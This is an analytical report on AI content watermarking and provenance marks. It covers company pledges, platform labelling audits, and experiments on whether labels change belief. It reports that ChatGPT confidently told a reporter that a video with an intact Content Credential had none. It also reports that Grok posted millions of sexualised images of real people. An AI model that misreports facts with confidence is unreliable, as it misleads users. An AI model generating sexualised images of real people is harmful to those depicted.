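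The companies said little in their defence. After the first audit, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok spoke to Indicator only on background, did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. When The Washington Post asked about its own test, Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon called Content Credentials one part of a wider strategy and said "adoption will take time". LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not reply.

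Two platforms have changed their approach since the second audit. In November 2026, X was testing software that detects and tags posts that may be AI-generated, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026). On 2 December, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Instagram was giving creators more responsibility for labeling their own AI images and videos.

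Instagram's approach works only if creators are honest or afraid of being caught. Some evidence from advertising is discouraging. Rijo (2026) reported in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that Resemble AI, which sells detection software, judged 3,379 advertising files on Facebook and Instagram to contain AI media and found that only two disclosed it. The company has an interest in finding undisclosed AI, and the result depends on its classifier being right, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Reading marks already in the files would not depend on the creator. California will require large platforms to disclose such data from 1 January 2027.

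### The same company in all three tests

OpenAI looks like a model signatory or a failure depending on which test one reads.

| Question | Evidence | Result for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Has it announced marks? | Company documents up to the end of 2024, scored by Wang and colleagues | 100% |
| Do its products apply them? | ChatGPT images inspected by Rijsbosch and colleagues in 2025 | Content Credentials; no invisible watermark found and no visible label |
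| Do they reach the public? | One Sora video that The Washington Post put on eight platforms in October 2025 | One notice, on YouTube; no Content Credential survived |
| Do they reach the public? | Images and videos that Indicator put on five platforms in March 2026 | All labelled on LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube; Instagram apparently could not read the metadata |

Timing explains part of the difference. LinkedIn and Pinterest did not label OpenAI's video in October 2025, but labelled everything from OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI's marks had not obviously changed in between, so the platforms had probably started reading them.

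The tests also covered different products. ChatGPT's images had Content Credentials in 2025, but whether Sora's videos had them depended on how the user saved the file. In early 2026, a reporter for The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the Content Credential, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without one (*ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*). This was a quick check, but like the user's test in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, it contradicts OpenAI's promise about Sora's metadata. The reporter also gave ChatGPT a video with an intact Content Credential, and the chatbot confidently answered that the video had none.

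OpenAI can mark a file, but it does not run Instagram or TikTok and cannot make them display a label. Counting every missing label as a promise that OpenAI broke would be unfair, particularly when the platform had promised to read the mark.

However, OpenAI chose which mark to rely on. Until May 2026, metadata was the only mark it was known to put on new images, and all eight platforms in the Washington Post's test stripped the metadata from the Sora video. OpenAI has kept its promise to mark images since early 2024, but it took almost three years from the pledge to apply a mark that is "robust" in the ordinary sense. For Sora, the evidence suggests that it did not fully keep even its own narrower promise about metadata.

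Google has less excuse, because it makes the generator, the watermark and the detector, and owns YouTube. It scored 100 per cent for announcements, and Gemini was the only one of 50 generators with two kinds of mark. Yet in October 2025 Google was among the companies that regularly failed to label content from their own tools. The second audit suggests that the problem persisted in March 2026. YouTube labelled about half of what Indicator posted, including everything from OpenAI. If Indicator posted roughly equal amounts from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and YouTube missed all of Meta's, it also missed about half of Google's.

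## What marking contributes, and the objections to it

Companies say they mark AI-generated content so that people can tell where it came from. As a case for marking as a responsible practice, this needs five premises:

1. Some harm comes from people not knowing that AI made a piece of content.
2. Most of that content comes from systems that mark it.
3. The marks survive ordinary use.
4. People see the result, or platforms see it and tell them.
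5. Knowing changes what people believe or do.

Marking prevents harm only where all five conditions hold, so modest failures compound. If 90 per cent of deceptive images carried a mark, 90 per cent of those marks survived and platforms labelled a third of the images whose marks survived, viewers would see a label on 27 per cent of deceptive images, and the label would prevent harm only if it changed what they believed.

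### Which harms depend on not knowing

Deception with AI-generated content clearly depends on people thinking it is real. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a dip in the stock market. It also describes fraudsters who used cloned voices and deepfakes to pose as senior staff and got companies to transfer millions. Realistic images also seem to make false claims more convincing. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), participants believed false headlines more when the images beside them were realistic and seemed to offer strong evidence.

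Other harms don't depend on anyone being deceived. In nine days around the start of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that just over three million contained sexualised imagery of men, women or children. Because Grok posted the images itself, viewers didn't need a watermark to know that AI had made them, and knowing this didn't help the people depicted.

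| Harm | What marking can contribute | What other safeguards have to do |
|---|---|---|
| An invented news picture | Tells viewers that AI made or altered it | Check whether the claim is true |
| A posted video that impersonates a real person | Lets the platform label or review it | Remove it and act against the account |
| A cloned voice on a live phone call | Very little, unless the phone's software looks for marks | Confirm the request by another route |
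| Sexualised images of real people | Evidence of which company's tool made them | Refuse to generate them; block copies |
| A genuine photograph with a false caption | Nothing | Check the facts |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Nothing | Test models, refuse requests, secure systems |

The companies present marking as one safeguard among several. OpenAI says that provenance "complements" its policies, classifiers, reporting channels and enforcement, which it uses to reduce deceptive uses such as election fakes and the misuse of people's likenesses. A policy forbids a use, a classifier tries to catch it, and enforcement can close the user's account. A mark becomes useful after all of these have failed, when a stranger sees the picture outside the product.

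X's risk assessments list a similar mixture of measures, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026): labels for synthetic media, software that looks for forbidden posts, and digital fingerprints that block known abusive images. For a sexualised image of a real person, a fingerprint is much more useful than a label, because it can block copies that a label would leave up.

It is reasonable for the companies' severe-risk frameworks to leave out marking, because a watermark on the instructions for a weapon would not make the instructions less dangerous.

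### Open-weight models and companies that stay out

Most popular generators now mark their output. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested ten widely used tools on 21 September 2026. They used each tool to make a realistic image and a video of a person walking down a street, or just one of these if the tool didn't offer both. Of the 17 files, 15 carried a machine-readable mark. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

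Grok's files had Content Credentials, although xAI has not signed the EU Code. Only the files from Google, OpenAI and the video company Runway had both Content Credentials and an invisible watermark that the researchers could detect. The researchers could check only for Google's and OpenAI's watermarks, so other companies may have used watermarks of their own. The test also took place ten weeks before the EU's deadline for older systems.

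But people who plan to deceive can choose an open-weight model and leave out the watermarking step. Researchers are trying to train the watermark into the model, so that its ordinary output carries the signal. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes a platform that does this for text and also trains the watermark to withstand later changes to the model. This makes removal harder, but anyone who wants to remove the watermark still has full access to the model.

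Developers of open-weight models can at least make marking easy for people who are willing to do it. Mistral openly released its text watermarking software in the summer of 2026, which helps start-ups that build products on open-weight models and have to comply with EU law. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that marking is on by default in the company's Vibe app, but customers of its API and Studio service have to turn it on.

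The better reply to the objection is that many deceivers don't plan much. The false picture of a veiled airport security agent came from OpenAI's tools and the false Maduro image from Google's, though both companies mark their images. Nobody knows what share of harmful fakes comes from mainstream products. Marking probably catches a larger share of jokes and opportunistic hoaxes than of organised campaigns, which have more reason to avoid it.

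### Editing, removal and forgery

For images, some outside evidence now supports Google's claim that its watermark survives ordinary use. Platforms had stripped most of the marks by the time Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts again, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their own, presumably because the watermarks had survived.

In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested four published watermarks, for text, audio, images and video, on five items each. The detectors found 19 of the 20 watermarks before any editing. The team then edited each item separately in two ways meant to resemble common user edits. The detectors found the watermark in 19 of the 20 edited images and videos, but in only one of the 20 edited text and audio items.

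Five items is a very small sample, and the team edited the text by having another AI model rewrite or summarise it, which is more than most people do to a paragraph they paste into an email. Even so, the text result fits the figure Rijo took from OpenAI's own tests, in which detection fell to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words were replaced. The phrase "ordinary use" therefore describes images much better than text.

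Deliberate removal is harder to withstand. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that no watermark can resist an attacker with unlimited resources. The companies can answer that marking is still worthwhile, since most people who share a fake did not make it and have no reason to attack its mark. That answer works for everyday deception but is much weaker for a government trying to influence a foreign election, which has the resources to attack the mark or run its own unmarked model.

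Forgery is in some ways the more serious objection, because it makes the mark a source of deception. If someone adds an AI company's watermark to a genuine photograph of a crime, the culprit has a technical-looking reason to dismiss the photograph as fake. Höltervennhoff and colleagues use the term "liar's dividend" for the general problem that, once convincing fakes are common, people can cast doubt on real evidence they dislike. Signed metadata is harder to forge, and a photographer whose camera signed the original file could produce it as evidence. Most photographs have no such record, so their owners would have to rely on other evidence, as they did before watermarks existed.

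### Platforms that drop or hide the marks

Platforms used to be the weakest part of the marking process, but they have improved. In the September test, they labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent) within 24 hours. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. Instagram had labelled only 14 per cent of the items in Indicator's March audit, although that audit used different files.

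A label may still be hard to find. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Six of Instagram's 14 labels were apparently there. Some failures are also hard to explain. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA metadata, but neither labelled any of the OpenAI content, which carried that metadata. YouTube had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March.

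In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", as well as some about AI. Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500. The platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes they found in contexts such as elections and public security. The deepfakes in these contexts had a median of 160,000 views.

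Marking by AI companies could not have closed the whole gap, because the researchers also counted realistic fakes made without AI, such as video game footage, and some posts may have predated the marks. But nearly all the uploads in the controlled test carried marks, and the platforms still missed 39 per cent of the uploads.

The law puts less pressure on platforms than on AI developers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks, including those to elections and public security. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as a possible measure but does not require them. Platforms may also have a commercial reason not to label AI content, since Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with content labelled as AI.

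An AI company can fairly reply that a platform cannot read a mark that nobody has applied. Others use marks too, including fact-checkers and people who run pictures through Google's detector, but they are usually already suspicious. A label would most help someone who scrolls past a convincing picture without suspecting it.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

Three survey experiments tested labels on AI images in simulated social media posts.

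Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one misleading post containing an AI image, with or without a label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 posts each to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, and asked whether they believed the claims. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and each half included both true and false claims. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users in Germany six AI images and six genuine photographs, and asked whether the events shown had happened. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images were labeled.

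| Experiment | Effect on labelled AI images | Effect on unlabelled images | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Belief fell by 0.14 standard deviations (first experiment) | Not tested | No significant change |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims, up from 82.1%, but also doubted more true ones | People believed more false claims that had human-made images | Not tested |
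| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Perceived authenticity fell by 0.27 standard deviations | Perceived authenticity rose by 0.057 standard deviations | Not tested |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A fall of 0.14 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile, which is a small effect. The increase from 82.1 to 84.9 per cent means labels helped 28 more people in every 1,000 to reject a false claim. That average includes a group in which the researchers deliberately left some AI images unlabelled, so consistent labels probably do slightly better.

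All three experiments therefore support the premise that knowing content is AI-generated changes how much people believe it. The evidence on behaviour is less encouraging. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" changed people's willingness to share a post by an insignificant 0.04 standard deviations. Labels reading "Manipulated" or "False" reduced sharing, and reduced belief by more, at 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations. However, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found, in two experiments with 11,044 people, that labels reduced both belief and willingness to share even when the claims were true.

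The loss of belief in true claims is a drawback of labeling, and it suggests that people read "made with AI" as "probably false". *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found the same reaction to true headlines and attributed it to readers assuming that AI had done all the work. A label that distinguished a blurred background from an invented scene might avoid some of this disbelief.

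The German experiment gives the clearest estimate of whether unlabelled content gains unearned trust. Seeing labels on some images made people trust unlabelled ones more, by about a fifth as much as a label reduced trust. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed genuine photographs and AI images separately, the increase was statistically significant only for the genuine photographs, where more trust is a benefit. The increase for unlabelled AI images was smaller and could have been due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect.

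A rough calculation shows how much this matters when platforms label only some fakes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an AI image's perceived authenticity by 0.091, and seeing labels elsewhere raised an unlabelled image's by 0.019. If the larger, combined estimate applied to every unlabelled fake, and all fakes had equal audiences, labelling would reduce belief in fakes overall once platforms labelled more than this share of them:

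0.019 ÷ (0.091 + 0.019) ≈ 17 per cent

The 33 per cent that Rijsbosch and colleagues found is comfortably above that. Partial labelling is therefore probably better than none for AI fakes.

The calculation leaves out misinformation that pairs a real picture with a false caption. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, labels made people more likely to believe these posts. Viewers may have taken the missing label as a sign that the claim was true, or been too focused on spotting AI to think about the caption. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just significant.

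Knowing that a video is fake does not fully cancel its effect either. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of a fictional official confessing to a bribe. In their second experiment, 275 Americans rated the official's guilt from −3 to +3. The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 after a warning that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 among people who saw a version that hid the confession. The warning therefore removed roughly 60 per cent of the video's effect. Each of these groups had fewer than 50 people, and some participants may have treated the fake confession as part of the story they were asked to judge.

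Labels may have less to correct in text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read short AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved people's support by almost ten points on a 100-point scale. Saying that an "expert AI model" had written them changed this effect by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant, although nearly everyone in that group believed the label. The researchers had corrected the factual errors, so readers had little reason to reject a sound argument because of its author. The word "expert" may also have made the labeled arguments more persuasive. Still, the experiment does not support a company's hope that text watermarks will protect people from AI persuasion.

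### Pledges without standards or audits

Even if all five premises held for a well-made mark, a company would still have to make one, and Nemecek and colleagues argue that voluntary pledges give it little reason to. Announcing a watermark improves a company's reputation whether or not the watermark works well. Making a robust one, and letting outsiders check it, costs money and helps attackers. A company that moves first may lose users to a competitor with no watermark, and it can't be sure that the next government will care. The easiest response to these incentives is a mark that satisfies the wording of the pledge and does little else, which the paper calls "symbolic compliance".

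Laws can have the same weakness if they require robustness without defining it. California's act requires a disclosure that is permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, and the EU Act has a similar qualification. Laws often leave numbers to technical standards, as American law does with air pollution limits, but no such standard exists yet for watermarks.

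The paper proposes three remedies. A shared set of tests would measure how many marks survive common edits at a fixed, low false-positive rate, and the scores would go in a public register. Accredited auditors would repeat the tests without seeing the company's keys. Regulators would require a minimum score for sensitive uses such as elections and education, and could fine or publicly list companies that fall short. The paper points out that Volkswagen's diesel engines passed the official laboratory test for years before outsiders tested the cars on real roads.

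Some current claims would look quite different if judged against a numerical threshold. To earn top marks for detection on the paper's draft scorecard, a detector must find at least 95 per cent of watermarks at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and at least 90 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Google DeepMind's published results for images would easily pass the second test, if an auditor could reproduce them. OpenAI's text watermark would fail the first on 200-token passages, for which Rijo reports a detection rate of about 80 per cent.

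The record of the White House pledge supports much of this argument. Wang and colleagues found that its wording was often too vague to show what a company had to do to satisfy it. However, "symbolic" is too harsh a word for some of what the companies did. Google built an image watermark that competitors later adopted, and marked Gemini's text for about two years without a legal duty or an obvious reward.

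Nemecek and colleagues are less persuasive about false confidence. They accept that flagging some misleading content can increase belief in the rest, and blame this on unaudited watermarks. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people were more easily misled by genuine pictures with false captions even in the group where every label was correct. This suggests that people would still read too much into the absence of a mark even if audits made marks more reliable.

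### The case for voluntary measures

The simplest argument for voluntary measures is that they can take effect sooner than laws. Google began watermarking images within weeks of the White House pledge, while the EU's marking duty took effect three years later.

Wang and colleagues criticize the White House pledge but also see advantages in voluntary measures. Companies can try different approaches, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and use the same method in countries with different laws. This freedom produced useful evidence, including OpenAI's experience with platforms repeatedly stripping metadata and Google's trial of text watermarking on live users. A detailed standard written in July 2023 might well have relied on metadata alone.

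The experiments also helped prepare for regulation. OpenAI says it drew on its earlier provenance work when it contributed to the EU Code. Letting companies help write their own rules is risky, and the Code's lack of minimum scores suits them. But Nemecek and colleagues accept that regulators cannot set a minimum score for a test that does not exist, so a trial period had to come first.

Against this, Wang and colleagues list the familiar weaknesses of voluntary commitments: no penalties, often no monitoring, and the chance that a public promise will look like action when nothing has changed. They add that voluntary measures tend to fail where many companies have to act together, which fits the history of marking rather well. Companies marked images in their own products, which each could do alone with little to lose. They did much worse on labels, which need the platforms' cooperation, and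 on text, where OpenAI feared losing users to rivals that didn't watermark. OpenAI and Anthropic started watermarking text only when the law required it.

The two sides disagree more about when to set standards and who should do the checking than about whether to have standards. Nemecek and colleagues found in September 2026 that outsiders could not verify most of the companies' assurances about text watermarks by testing the products. Signatories of the EU Code must already test their marks and keep the results for regulators. If they published those results with the test material, outsiders could start checking them before any official standard is ready.
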